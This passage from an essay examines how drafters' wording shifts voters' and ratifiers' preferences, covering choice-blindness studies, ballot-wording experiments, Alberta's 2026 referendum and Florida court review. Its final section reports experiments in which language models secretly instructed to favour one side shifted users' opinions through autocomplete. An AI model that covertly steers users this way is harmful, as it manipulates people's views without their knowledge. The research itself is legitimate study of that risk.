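The methods differ too much to compare the results directly. The Argentine website told participants that an algorithm had matched them with the other candidate, which is less convincing than adding up one's own answers. But people who resisted gave similar reasons in different countries. About half of the Swedes whose vote didn't change mentioned their ideological identity or how they had voted before, and Argentines spoke of strong feelings against the other party. A voter can accept several altered opinions and still vote for a familiar party. Someone voting on a school loan or a contract clause may have no such familiar choice, so the Argentine and American results are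 less reassuring for those cases.

### Whether the new attitudes last

In the election studies, the experimenters revealed the trick too soon to show whether the changed attitudes would have lasted. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, waited a week before telling participants. They ran the experiment with 140 people, then repeated it with 232. A tablet moved two of each person's answers on policy questions to the other side of the scale. Participants could press a button to change any answer, but they accepted about half of the alterations.

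A few minutes later, participants answered the same questions on paper. Where they had accepted an alteration, 73% of their new answers in the first experiment and 67% in the second were on the opposite side of the scale from their original answers. A week later, the figures were 41% and 47%, compared with 12% and 17% for unaltered answers.

These percentages exaggerate the effect of the trick, because people with weak views are more likely to accept an alteration and may also be more likely to drift without one. Since the assignment was random, a fairer comparison is between all the altered answers, including those that participants corrected, and the unaltered ones. On that measure, the trick moved answers by about 13 and 12 mm on a 100 mm scale after a few minutes, and by about 5 and 7 mm after a week. The effect is modest, but it came from a single false record of two answers, without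 any argument.

Half of the participants only had to confirm where their answers stood on the scale, while the others also had to explain them. Among people who accepted an alteration to their answers, giving their own reasons increased the immediate shift by about 10 mm. A public body that asks voters why they support a proposal, to find out whether they really do, could therefore strengthen a preference that the drafter had just supplied.

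### What this has in common with ratification

Choice blindness is the laboratory result closest to ratification. The experimenter drafted a set of political positions, and the participant could correct any of them before endorsing them. Under the veto test, that endorsement counts as evidence that the positions fitted the participant's preferences, but the experimenters had the participant's original answers and could see that it wasn't. Someone judging a referendum or a signed contract usually has no such record, and the ratifier's explanation can't replace it, even if it is sincere.

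Participants in these experiments believed they had written the answers themselves, whereas a voter knows that someone else wrote the ballot question and may be more suspicious of it. The experiments therefore apply best when a drafter puts the ratifiers' own wishes or opinions into words, as when a lawyer summarizes a client's instructions or an AI assistant drafts a user's opinion.

People can also miss a swap when they judge text that an AI system wrote. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two chatbot replies, a task that AI companies use to train their models. Four times per person, the next page presented the rejected reply as the chosen one. Participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant picked a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then was shown the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, and praised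 it as "specific and accurate". The texts were unfamiliar and nothing depended on the answers, so people would probably detect more swaps in a proposal that mattered to them.

Nine of Wu's participants never objected to the swap but described it in a questionnaire afterwards. In Argentina, people were less confident about altered answers even when they did not correct them. People can therefore approve something despite doubts that they would reveal if asked how confident they were.

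### Strong views, experts and high stakes

People are more likely to correct an altered answer when they were confident in the original. In the two experiments by Strandberg and colleagues on lasting change, participants had rated their confidence at 70 and 77 out of 100 for the answers they later corrected, and at 56 and 58 for those whose alteration they accepted. But in the moral survey, about a third of the reversals went unnoticed even when the original rating was at the very end of the scale. General political commitment is a less reliable predictor. During the 2010 campaign, Swedes who called themselves politically engaged or certain of their views were no better at spotting altered answers, although politically active people did better on current issues in the moral survey. People who did well on three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers also corrected more of the altered answers.

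The classic experiment on wording is Tversky and Kahneman's from 1981, which described a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% of participants chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When told that 400 people would die under that programme, only 22% chose it. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people across 36 samples and found the effect again, at about half its original size. The evidence for wording effects is therefore much stronger than the evidence for decoys, though a drafter should not count on a swing of 50 points.

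Expertise does not remove the effect. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they read about survival than about mortality, even when the probabilities are identical. In 1982 McNeil and colleagues asked doctors to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Of the doctors shown survival rates, 84% chose surgery, compared with 50% of those shown death rates. However, the patient was hypothetical, and each doctor saw only one version of the figures.

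Experiments have tested real stakes only in a limited way. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students could win at most $8, and the casino customers had at least chosen to gamble there, but neither case resembles a decision that someone has weeks to consider. Referendum voters can also hear the other side describe the same proposal in its own words, whereas nobody pointed out to the participants in these experiments what the wording left out.

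## Experiments that change only the words on the ballot

Pollsters can test whether the wording of a ballot question affects how people vote. In a split-ballot experiment, they give randomly chosen groups different versions of the question. If the groups are large enough, they are alike on average, so a clear difference in their answers must come from the wording.

In November 2016, Pennsylvanians voted on raising the retirement age for state judges from 70 to 75. The ballot question gave the new age but not the current one, which had appeared in an earlier version written for the May primary. That September, pollsters tested both versions and a plain-language version of their own on registered voters. According to the Franklin & Marshall College Poll's *Ballot Initiatives*, 64% said they would vote yes to the November text, 45% to the May text and 37% to the plain one.

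The amendment passed by 51% to 49%. The pollsters think the lead shrank because many voters learned what the question left out from news coverage of the wording and of a lawsuit over it. A September poll can differ from a November result for other reasons too, but the margin was so small that even a fraction of the 19-point gap between the two official versions would have decided the vote.

### Reminding voters of the status quo

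A ratifier compares the proposal with the status quo, so it may matter whether the question describes the status quo. Barber, Gordon and colleagues tested this in *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*, using five policies affecting minority rights. Their neutral question on marriage was "Should marriage between same-sex couples be recognized under the state constitution?" In a second version, they told people that state law did not recognise such marriages and asked, "Should the law be amended to grant same-sex couples the right to marry?" In the third, they told people that the law did recognise them and asked whether to eliminate the right.

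Barber and colleagues report that the reminders changed the vote by 5 to 8 percentage points and affected the least informed people most. The appendix to *Status quo bias in ballot wording* gives the averages across all five policies, from 5,720 answers. With the neutral wording, 78% favoured the minority's right. Support fell to 70% when the question stated that the group did not have the right, while 76% voted to keep the right when the question stated that the group already had it.

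If people simply favoured whatever was in force, that last figure should have been above 78%. One possible reason it wasn't is that a yes vote now meant taking the right away, which a hurried reader could miss.

The effect also varied widely between policies. On same-sex marriage, support was 83%, 81% and 82% in the three versions, so the reminders made almost no difference. On voting by people under guardianship for mental illness, 59% supported the right in the neutral version, but only 39% did when the question stated that the law prohibited it. On gambling on tribal land, some of the difference may come from differences in the proposals, because the neutral question was about allowing high-stakes gambling, while the version that described it as already legal proposed outlawing gambling of any kind.

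Robinson and Warshaw (2023), in *Ballot Measure Status Quo Bias Survey Experiments*, found a less consistent pattern when they studied why ballot measures often do worse or better than issue polls suggest. They compared an ordinary poll question with one that mentioned the status quo and one in ballot language, on Medicaid expansion, parental consent for abortion, background checks for guns and marijuana reform. They concluded that status quo bias probably explains part of the gap between polls and results, but that its effect was not always in the direction they had predicted.

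### Titles, amounts and plain words

A ballot title can affect how people vote even when it is shorter than the question. In *Ballot Titles and Voter Decision Making on Ballot Questions*, Hastings and Cann (2014) showed 828 people a measure against same-sex marriage under one of two titles. About 39% voted for it under "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry", and slightly more than 50% under "Protect Marriage". The Journalist's Resource's *State ballot questions and the power of wording* adds that the titles had little or no effect on people with a college education.

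Participants could also abstain, and Hastings and Cann found that the titles mainly changed who abstained. Few people seem to have moved from supporting same-sex marriage to opposing it. A drafter could therefore win a majority without changing anyone's ideal point, if the title leads enough opponents to abstain.

A tax increase can look large or small depending on the unit. Ted Rossier asked 502 people about a tax increase for public education, in an experiment summarised in The Journalist's Resource's *Ballot measures* (2022). When the question described the increase as an extra "one cent per dollar", 60% supported it, compared with a third when it was described as "a 22 percent increase". *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast* (Lucas, 2026) reports that Rossier also found experienced voters were no less affected by wording than inexperienced ones.

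Stating what a tax will pay for can increase support for it. Braidwood (2016), in *You Want To Spend My Money How?*, asked people, most of them students, about raising a county's waste collection fee by $1.75 a month. One version said the money would pay for maintaining and running the waste system. The other was the same length but didn't explain the purpose. In this and similar tests, with samples of 341 and 689, people were more likely to support the specific version and felt more certain about how the government would spend the money.

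Difficult wording may have the opposite effect. Shulman, Sweitzer and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Vote Choice and Election Outcomes from Ballot Wording*, studied measures that had received little news coverage and no campaign money. Their 240 participants, all registered voters in Ohio, voted by computer on real measures from other states, 40 in one experiment and 24 in another. They were more likely to vote yes when the text used common words, and more likely to vote no or abstain when it was hard to follow. Based on a related study of eye movements, several of the same researchers warned that drafters could unintentionally influence a result this way, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Direct Democracy*.

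In the first experiment, 85% of the measures passed both in the laboratory and in the real election, and in the second, 87.5% did. Wayne (2024), in *Yes, No, or No Idea?*, takes this match as a sign that ease of reading accurately predicts whether voters will support a measure. But when nearly every measure passes, the two sets of results will match well whatever the cause. The measures also dealt with different subjects, so this evidence is weaker than a comparison of two versions of one question. Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections, scored 800 measures for readability and found the reverse pattern. Its managing editor for ballot measures told Lucas that measures with more complex language were somewhat more likely to pass.

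The number of provisions in a measure may also matter. *All or Nothing* (2026) randomly varied how a survey asked people about their support for three real measures from 2022. It found a negativity bias: what people disliked counted for more than what they liked. The bias was strongest on the most complex and least polarised measure.

### When voters hear from the other side

In most of these experiments, people had little information beyond the ballot text. Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan tested what happens when they have slightly more. In 2010 they showed about 6,100 Americans differently worded versions of two measures, California's ban on same-sex marriage and a Colorado proposal to lift a ban on public funding for abortions. Burnett told Lucas that they had picked issues on which most voters should not have been persuadable, yet simple changes to the text had significant effects. The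 effects were much smaller when people also saw endorsements from prominent interest groups.

An endorsement is a useful shortcut because a voter who knows where a trusted group stands doesn't have to infer from the title what the measure does. Few people will read the law itself. In a smaller follow-up survey, Burnett and Kogan placed a highlighted link to the full text just below the summary, and only 6% of participants clicked it.

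Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied what happens when people hear competing descriptions, or frames, of an issue. According to adambrown.info's *Chong and Druckman framing public opinion in competitive democracies*, they argue that earlier experiments exaggerated the importance of framing because participants saw one side's frame or none. Chong and Druckman wrote a strong and a weak frame for each side of two issues, limits on urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally, and gave people different combinations. Opposing frames only partly cancelled each other out. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people heard it, so a drafter with a strong frame could still gain from it if opponents had only a weak one.

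Arguments against a measure may also sway people more than arguments for it. The Journalist's Resource describes two surveys in which Joshua Dyck and Shanna Pearson-Merkowitz gave people a short argument for or against one of six measures. The opposing arguments reduced support by about 9 to 24 points. On abortion in the second trimester, the opposing argument increased opposition by almost 10%, while the supporting one raised support by less than 1%. An active opposition could therefore more than undo the benefit of favourable wording.

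Burnett told Lucas that no one can know for certain whether wording decided a real election, because that would require running it twice. California came close to doing this in 2010, through an administrative failure. Courts ordered changes to the ballot language for two propositions, but Fresno County printed the old text while the rest of the state used the new one. Binder, Childers and Johnson (2015) compared the results in *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior*. They found that the wording affected the vote on Proposition 22, a little-noticed measure about dividing tax revenue between state and local government. They found no statistically significant effect on Proposition 23, a vigorously campaigned attempt to overturn California's global-warming law.

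Many measures are closer to Proposition 22. In telephone surveys of Arkansas voters one or two weeks before the 2014 and 2016 elections, more than half did not know that any measure would be on the ballot. Researchers estimated that only about one in four could identify even one. Voters who don't notice the campaign still see the drafter's words when they vote on a measure, but they don't see its opponents' arguments.

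### A tax warning on Texas ballots

The largest recent study of ballot wording is about school bonds, the same kind of loan as the school board's in the earlier examples. In 2019, Texas passed a law requiring every ballot question on a school bond to include the phrase "THIS IS A PROPERTY TAX INCREASE". Ballot questions on bonds for other local purposes, such as roads or water, did not have to include it. *Property Tax Salience and Public Good Investment* (Heller and Lyon, 2026) compares school bonds with these other bonds, using data on 5,053 bond elections between 2012 and 2024.

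The pass rate for school bonds fell from 76% before the change to 63% after it, while the rate for other local bonds fell from 92% to 88%. The drop for school bonds was about 9 points larger, which is roughly the effect Heller and Lyon attribute to the warning. They assume that the two rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Because the pandemic could have changed attitudes to schools in particular, they also compared Texas with North Carolina, whose ballot text stayed the same during the years they used. This gave a larger but less precise estimate of 12 points.

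The warning cut the pass rate by 23 points and the yes vote by 12.5 points in November elections, but had no measurable effect at other times of year. Turnout is higher in November, and the typical voter is younger and less informed, which fits the earlier findings about who responds to wording. But Texas law protects homeowners aged 65 or over from property tax increases, so the older voters who dominate lower-turnout elections have less reason to care about the warning. The effect did not fade over five years. Heller and Lyon estimate that the average district raised about $61 million less in that time, a loss of more than half.

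### Misreading a proposal and coming to want it

A change of wording can gain votes either by changing what voters want or by leading them to misread what the measure would do. In the agenda-setter model, with the status quo at 0 and a proposal at 0.8, a ratifier whose ideal point is 0.25 votes no if they read the question correctly. If the wording makes the proposal appear to be at 0.4, they vote yes, because 0.4 is closer to their ideal point than 0 is. They also vote yes if the wording moves their ideal point to 0.4, since they will then accept anything up to 0.8.

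Voters can also misread the status quo. Suppose a Pennsylvanian thought judges should retire at 70 and didn't know that they already had to. A question about retirement at 75 could look like a new limit, so she might vote yes to make judges leave earlier. Her vote would instead help keep them in office five years longer, though her ideal point would still be 70.

Ballot wording makes the veto test circular only when it changes what voters want. Approval is also poor evidence when voters misread the proposal, but their preferences remain an independent standard, and anyone can show that the proposal fails to meet it by explaining what the proposal does. If the wording has changed their preferences, voters may still approve the proposal after hearing the same explanation.

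Framing is a less clear case in between. *Framing Effects in Referendums on European Integration* (Hobolt 2009) uses a common formula in which a voter's attitude is the sum of *v* × *w* over everything the voter considers, where *v* is how well the proposal does on some point, such as the economy or national sovereignty, and *w* is how much weight that point gets. Persuasion changes *v*, while framing mainly changes *w* or brings a new consideration to mind. A voter who gives more weight to the economy after reading the question has not misread anything. Braidwood argues that wording of this kind brings different considerations to mind without changing preferences. In the agenda-setter model, however, the voter's ideal point already reflects these weights, so changing the weights moves the ideal point and the circularity returns.

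Most of the experiments can't separate these explanations, because they record only how people voted. Barber and colleagues' reminders could have made people more cautious about change or told them something about the law. Burnett and Kogan counted confusion as part of the effect, since a strategic drafter might want voters to mistake one policy for another. Rossier's "22 percent" may have led some people to expect a much bigger bill. The Pennsylvania test is clearer evidence of misreading, because only some versions included a relevant fact.

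Heller and Lyon come closest to separating the two, in a 2025 survey experiment with 1,485 Texan adults. Everyone considered a hypothetical school bond. One group saw no warning, another saw the warning that Texas requires, and a third saw that warning with an estimate of the yearly cost for a $100,000 home. The table gives the results for the group that saw no warning and how much the other two groups differed from it.

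| Ballot text | Would support the bond | Considered property taxes | Considered the condition of school buildings | Expected rise in housing costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 85% | 29% | 76% | $43 |
| Warning alone | 12 points lower | 16 points higher | 12 points lower | $4 higher (not significant) |
| Warning and a cost of $1.10 a year | 2 points lower (not significant) | 29 points higher | 4 points lower (not significant) | $19 lower |
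| Warning and a cost of $110 a year | 18 points lower | 29 points higher | 16 points lower | $7 higher (not significant) |

Telling people that the tax increase would be $1.10 a year restored their support for the bond, as would be expected if people who see the warning alone assume a large increase. Heller and Lyon estimate that people treat the warning alone like an announced increase of about $68, a figure they get by drawing a straight line between the results for the two versions that stated an amount. They conclude that the warning causes mistaken votes when the real increase is small and prevents them when it is large. Some Texas districts expect to repay their bonds without raising the tax rate, but their ballots carry the same warning. Even there, the warning is not clearly false, since taxes might have fallen if voters had rejected the bond.

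Misreading doesn't explain all the results. The warning alone lowered support for the bond by 12 points without making people expect significantly higher housing costs. People who saw the $1.10 figure expected lower costs than those who saw no warning, but they were no more supportive of the bond. Heller and Lyon suggest that merely thinking about property taxes may make voters harder to satisfy. The question about housing costs is an imperfect check, because even people who had just read that the bond would cost $110 a year did not expect significantly higher costs.

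The recovery at $1.10 also doesn't rule out that the warning changed people's priorities. Even if it made them dislike property taxes twice as much, they would still have almost nothing to object to at that price. A clearer test would give two groups the $110 figure and show only one of them the warning in capitals. Both groups would know the cost, so any difference between them would be hard to attribute to misreading it.

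Researchers can also ask people what policy they want and check whether their votes match. Pierce (2024), in *How Ballot Measure Wording Affects Preference-Consistent Voting*, designed a survey experiment that uses this comparison to test whether complex language makes people more likely to vote against their policy preferences. The comparison can reveal misreading, but if people state their preference only after reading the ballot text, it can't show whether the text changed what they want, because their preference and vote will still agree. To detect such a change, researchers need to record the preference first, as the choice-blindness experimenters did.

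## Governments that word their own questions: Alberta and Florida in 2026

Unlike the researchers who tested ballot wording, a government that calls a referendum usually has a stake in the answers. On 19 October 2026, the Canadian province of Alberta asked its voters ten questions. Premier Danielle Smith and her cabinet had decided the wording of every one.

Smith announced nine of the questions in February, after a round of town-hall meetings, and added a tenth, on separation from Canada, in May. The cabinet made them official through orders in council, which don't need a vote in the legislature. According to Elections Alberta's *Referendum Results*, these orders made the answers to questions 1 to 5 and 10 non-binding. Voters could not amend the questions. Elections Alberta's *Referendum* states that the agency, which ran the vote, may not interpret the questions the government provides,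 so it could not explain them to voters.

CTV News' *Albertans divided on immigration questions after rejecting separation. Live updates* (2026) reports that the government also urged people to vote yes on the first nine questions, while Smith argued for remaining in Canada on the tenth. In April it had launched a website to inform voters, which critics called a biased use of public money. The same government therefore wrote the questions, argued for particular answers and would decide what to do about the results.

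### Nine questions and a preferred answer

Questions 1 to 5 dealt with immigration, public services and voter identification. Questions 6 to 9 proposed working with other willing provinces to change the Canadian constitution. Many of the nine questions included a reason to vote yes. In question 1, the government asked for support in "decreasing immigration to more sustainable levels", which presupposes that the current level is not sustainable enough. Smith had made the same argument, saying that immigration was a benefit but had to be economically sustainable (Farrell, 2026, *Albertans split in early returns on remaining 9 referendum questions*). Critics called the questions anti-immigrant dog-whistling.

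Question 1 also combined several aims. A yes vote supported more provincial control over immigration in order to reduce it, favour economic migrants and give Albertans "first priority" for new jobs. A voter who wanted the job priority but not the reduction had no way to say so.

Questions 3 and 4 began "Assuming that all Canadian citizens and permanent residents continue to qualify" for services as they do now, which assured most voters that the proposal would cost them nothing. Question 4 then asked about charging people with non-permanent immigration status a "reasonable fee" for health care and education. Few people would support an unreasonable fee, and the government did not name an amount. Someone who would accept $50 a year and someone who would accept $2,000 could both vote yes.

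In the agenda-setter model, the ratifier knows where the proposal lies on the line. Question 4 didn't specify the fee, so voters had to assume one, and each could pick one they liked. The government could choose the actual fee after it had their approval. A yes to this question is therefore weaker evidence than a yes in the model, even if the wording changed nobody's preferences.

A word can be accurate and still favour one side. Canada's Senate is unelected, but putting "unelected" in a question about abolishing it gives voters an argument for abolition. Leaving out a fact can have a similar effect. Question 5 asked whether people should have to prove their citizenship to vote in provincial elections, without mentioning that voting was already limited to citizens. A voter who didn't know this could have thought that a yes vote would make non-citizens ineligible.

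The table gives the official results. The last column shows the share of people who answered yes in an October poll by the firm Pollara, excluding those who were not sure. Pollara shortened several of the questions.

| Question | Proposal | Wording that favours a yes | Official yes vote | Yes in Pollara's poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More provincial control over immigration | "more sustainable levels" | 54.8% | 64% |
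| 2 | Limit provincially funded programmes to citizens, permanent residents and people with a status Alberta approves | None obvious | 52.5% | 65% |
| 3 | Make people with non-permanent status wait 12 months for social support | Reassurance to citizens and permanent residents | 53.1% | 66% |
| 4 | Charge people with non-permanent status for health care and education | "reasonable fee", and the same reassurance | 51.8% | 62% |
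| 5 | Require proof of citizenship to vote | None obvious | 58.1% | 68% |
| 6 | Let provinces select the judges of their higher courts | None obvious | 45.4% | 51% |
| 7 | Abolish the Senate | "unelected" | 47.3% | 53% |
| 8 | Let provinces opt out of federal programmes and keep the money | "intrude on provincial jurisdiction" | 42.4% | 46% |
| 9 | Give provincial laws priority over federal ones in some conflicts | "better protect provincial rights from federal interference" | 44.2% | 51% |

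The first five questions passed and the four constitutional ones failed. Three days after the vote, The Canadian Press (2026) reported in *Some referendum questions flip to ‘no’ as the count continues in Alberta* that more of the constitutional questions had moved from yes to no during the count.

### What the nine results can show

Nobody knows how Albertans would have voted on neutral versions of these questions, because the government put one version to everyone. But Questions 1 to 4 each passed with less than 55% of the vote. A loss of 5 points, the low end of what Barber and colleagues found when they added reminders of the status quo, would have defeated all four, while Question 5 would still have passed.

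After the vote, Smith needed the immigration results to serve as a mandate. Kavanagh (2026), in *What will Alberta’s ‘clear mandate’ on immigration look like now?*, reports that critics thought her mandate was slim and left more questions than answers. The critics have the stronger argument. Although 52% voted yes to a "reasonable fee", they may have had very different amounts in mind, so a majority could still oppose every fee the government might set.

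The failed questions are better evidence of the limits of a drafter's power. The government chose the subjects, wrote the text and campaigned for a yes, but still lost four times. Questions 8 and 9 had some of the most one-sided wording on the ballot and the lowest yes votes. Question 5 had almost no one-sided wording and the highest yes vote. This shows that loaded phrases were not enough to pass an unpopular proposal, but the comparison can't measure the effect of wording because the questions covered different subjects.

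The yes vote on question 1 ranged from 27.5% in Edmonton-Strathcona to 78.5% in Rimbey-Rocky Mountain House-Sundre. Voters in both districts read the same words, so the 51-point gap must come from differences between the voters and what they had heard elsewhere. The wording could still have added a few points everywhere, which is all the government needed on the immigration questions. It could also have cost votes if people who distrusted the government took a phrase like "more sustainable levels" as a warning.

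Polls offer a rough way to compare wordings, though their samples, dates and polling firms differ. In September the Angus Reid Institute, a non-profit pollster, warned that the wording might overstate support for some of the government's proposals. Yet some plainer versions drew at least as much support. In March, the firm Leger asked people whether they would "support or oppose" the policies in questions 2, 3 and 4, without naming the Alberta government or including the reassurance. Support was between 63% and 66%. In August, Research Co. used the official text and found support of 58% to 60%. Opinion may have changed over those five months, so the lower figures don't show that the official wording reduced support.

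Question 9 offers only weak evidence to the contrary. Among people with an opinion, support was 58% in August, when Research Co. used the official text, and 51% in October, when Pollara left out the phrase about protecting provincial rights. But support for question 6, which had no comparable phrase to remove, fell by about the same amount between those polls, from 59% to 51%.

On all nine questions, the yes vote was 4 to 13 points lower than in Pollara's poll. People who were unsure may have voted no, or the campaign may have changed some minds. An unrepresentative sample is not an obvious explanation, since the firm's October figures on separation were close to the final result. Whatever the cause, a poll that used the drafter's own phrases did not accurately predict how people voted after weeks of hearing from both sides.

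### The options on question 10

The government's main choice on separation was which options to offer. Two groups had already proposed direct questions through petitions. One, led by the former politician Thomas Lukaszuk, wanted to ask, "Do you agree that Alberta should remain in Canada?" Elections Alberta verified more than 404,000 signatures on its petition. The other, a separatist group, wanted to ask whether Alberta should become a sovereign country and cease to be a province.

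On 13 May a court struck down the separatist petition because its organisers had not properly consulted Indigenous peoples, whose treaty rights separation would affect. Eight days later, Smith announced the government's own question. Another judge ordered officials to check the signatures anyway, in case an appeal succeeded, and in July Elections Alberta's *Citizen Initiative Petition Verification Completed, Results Announced* (2026) reported that the petition had passed the threshold of 177,732. The cabinet had already fixed the ballot's two options in an order in council on 28 May, as CFJC Today's *Alberta Premier Smith’s government formalizes Oct. 19 separation question* (2026) describes.

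Option one was that Alberta should remain a province of Canada, and option two was that the government should begin the legal process required to hold a binding referendum on separation. Neither option was a vote to leave. A win for option two would have led at most to another vote, and even that was not certain because question 10 was non-binding.

With these options, support for option two is not the same as support for separation and could be higher. An Albertan who wants to stay in Canada might choose option two because she thinks only a binding vote will settle the matter. If asked directly, she would choose to stay.

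A poll taken just after Smith's announcement fits this. In the Angus Reid Institute's *Alberta Separation* (2026), 60% of Albertans chose to remain when they read the official question, and 35% chose to begin the process. The pollsters also asked the same 800 people to imagine a simpler question, whether Alberta should "leave Canada and become its own independent country or stay in Canada" (quoted in MaplePolls' *Alberta independence referendum polls*, 2026). On that question, 67% chose to stay and 30% to leave.

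The same people answered both questions between 22 and 24 May, so differences between samples or dates can't explain the gap. The order of the questions might have affected it, since people had already thought about the official version. The pollsters also described the imagined referendum as binding, which raised the stakes. The two questions offered different things, so someone with perfectly stable preferences could answer them differently, and the gap isn't strictly a framing effect.

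The comparison would have been useless if it had relied on two different pollsters. In mid-October, Angus Reid and Leger both asked the official question within days of each other. Angus Reid found 34% for option two and Leger found 21%, with 4% undecided. That 13-point gap is more than twice the 5 points between option two and leaving in the May survey.

Some people may also have misunderstood the official question, which was 37 words long. In May, 51% of Albertans called it confusing, as did 38% of those who had voted for Smith's United Conservative Party. Smith said she had designed it to "appease both sides of the debate", but 58% of Albertans agreed that her only reason for calling the referendum was to appease separatists in her party.

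The options suited Smith, whose party was divided. Her party's past voters favoured beginning the process by 64% to 30%, while the province as a whole wanted to stay. By offering a further vote instead of independence, she could give separatists a place on the ballot without risking an immediate mandate to leave. The May poll suggests that this choice reduced support for remaining, although Smith campaigned for remain. Drafters may choose options to limit the damage from an unwelcome result as well as to win.

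The wording did not change which side won. Lavallee-Koenig (2026), in *Alberta referendum official results*, reports that 1,556,316 people voted to remain and 520,233 for the separation process, or 74.9% to 25.1%, a margin too large for a 7-point wording effect to reverse. The result is also good evidence that voters would have rejected a direct question on leaving, since fewer people in the May poll wanted to leave than wanted to begin the process. Smith promised the next day not to hold a second referendum on independence.

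Adding question 10 may have affected the results of the other nine. About 2.2 million people cast ballots, compared with fewer than 1.8 million in the 2023 provincial election. Some of them probably came to vote on separation and answered the other questions while they were there. If most of these voters wanted to stay in Canada and were wary of quarrels with its federal government, question 10 could have helped defeat the four constitutional questions. The published totals can't confirm this explanation, but districts with more support for the separation process also tended to give the government more yes votes, which is consistent with it.

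### What courts can correct

In some US states, opponents of a ballot measure can ask a court to review its official description before the vote. In August 2026, a Florida court ruled that the ballot summary of Amendment 3, a proposed change to the state constitution, was both misleading and an endorsement of the measure, and ordered a rewrite. Florida law requires the summary to explain an amendment's chief purpose in clear and unambiguous language. Judges compare the two and ask whether a voter who read only the summary would know what they were voting on.

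Florida's Supreme Court has enforced this standard even after voters approved a measure. In 1998 the legislature proposed an amendment whose title began "Preservation of the Death Penalty". The amendment would also have replaced Florida's ban on "cruel or unusual" punishment with the narrower federal ban on "cruel and unusual" punishment. About 73% of voters approved it, but in *Armstrong v. Harris* (2000) the court struck it down because the ballot had not made this second effect clear.

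The legislature tried again in 2002 with different ballot text, and about 70% of voters approved. The electorate had changed in those four years, but the result suggests that most voters would have approved the amendment in 1998 even with an accurate description. The court only had to decide whether the 1998 wording gave voters fair notice, which judges can assess by reading it. Determining whether better wording would have changed the result would have required an experiment before the vote.

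Winning such a case doesn't necessarily mean that someone neutral will rewrite the summary. When a court rejects a summary written by Florida's legislature, state law generally gives the job of correcting it to the attorney general, an elected politician.

Arizona courts also ruled on disputed descriptions in August 2026 and let one stand. State law requires a committee of legislators to write an impartial analysis of each measure for a pamphlet sent to voters, but judges have allowed the committee some latitude. In 2024 the committee used the phrase "unborn human being" in its analysis of a proposed right to abortion. A lower court ordered it to remove the phrase, but the state's Supreme Court held that the analysis substantially complied with the law. Voters approved the measure anyway, by about 62% to 38%.

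These standards mainly address wording that voters might misread. A rule against endorsement also covers summaries that recommend a measure without misleading anyone about it, but it applies only to the official text. If a judge removes a flattering phrase from the ballot, the measure's supporters can still use it in their advertisements.

Courts would also have had trouble applying an accuracy test to much of Alberta's ballot. A Florida judge can compare a summary with the amendment it describes, but Alberta's government was seeking support for laws it had not yet written. A court could not have checked whether "reasonable fee" was accurate, because nobody had set the fee. An impartiality rule might have removed "reasonable", but voters still would not have known how large the fee would be.

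Question 10 would probably have passed either test, since it described both options accurately. Its influence came from the absence of a third option, to leave Canada. A court that reviews descriptions doesn't normally tell a government which alternatives to put on the ballot, choose which subjects go to a vote, or separate the aims that a government has combined in one question.

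## AI writing assistants that lean to one side

Everyone in Alberta voted on the same ten questions, so pollsters could test the wording and critics could object to it in public. An AI writing assistant offers different words to each user, often while they are still working out what they think. Autocomplete, a common kind, suggests how to finish a sentence in an email or document. Users can accept, edit or ignore every suggestion, which gives them more freedom than a voter who can only say yes or no, but experiments have found that a one-sided assistant still shifts their opinions.

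### The first experiment, in 2023

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others used an editor connected to the language model GPT-3, which suggested text in grey about a second and a half after they stopped typing. They could accept the suggested words with the tab key, ask for a new suggestion or keep typing. For one group, the model had hidden instructions to explain why social media was good for society, and for the other, why it was bad.

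People in each group were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's side. Convenience explains some of this, since the people who finished fastest leaned furthest towards the assistant's side. But those who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences also leaned that way, about half as much.

Participants then gave their own opinion in a survey. In the control group, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the positive assistant. That is a shift of 0.22 standard deviations, which is small by psychology's usual standards. The negative assistant shifted opinion by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction.

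The researchers asked participants only at the end what they had believed before the task, because stating a view at the start might have committed them to it. These recollections also differed, by 14% of a standard deviation, depending on which assistant people had used. Asking ratifiers afterwards what they used to think is therefore a poor way to find out whether a draft changed their minds.

### Two experiments with better controls

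*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, in which several of the same researchers improved the design. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's position. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the methods and includes an interview with Williams-Ceci.

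In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. A control group wrote unaided. A second group saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the model's arguments before writing. Everyone then gave their opinion in a survey that included unrelated questions to disguise its purpose.

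In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 took the liberal side on some topics and the conservative side on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued with a claim that the death penalty violates the US Constitution.

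People who had used the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who had not, on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes). In the second experiment, people who used the biased assistant moved away from the opinions they had given weeks earlier, while the control group did not.

Half a point is an eighth of the distance from no to yes. An attitude scale is not the same as the line in the agenda-setter model, but if a ratifier's ideal point on that line rose by an eighth, from 0.25 to 0.375, the largest proposal they would accept would rise from 0.5 to 0.75.

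### Unnoticed bias and failed warnings

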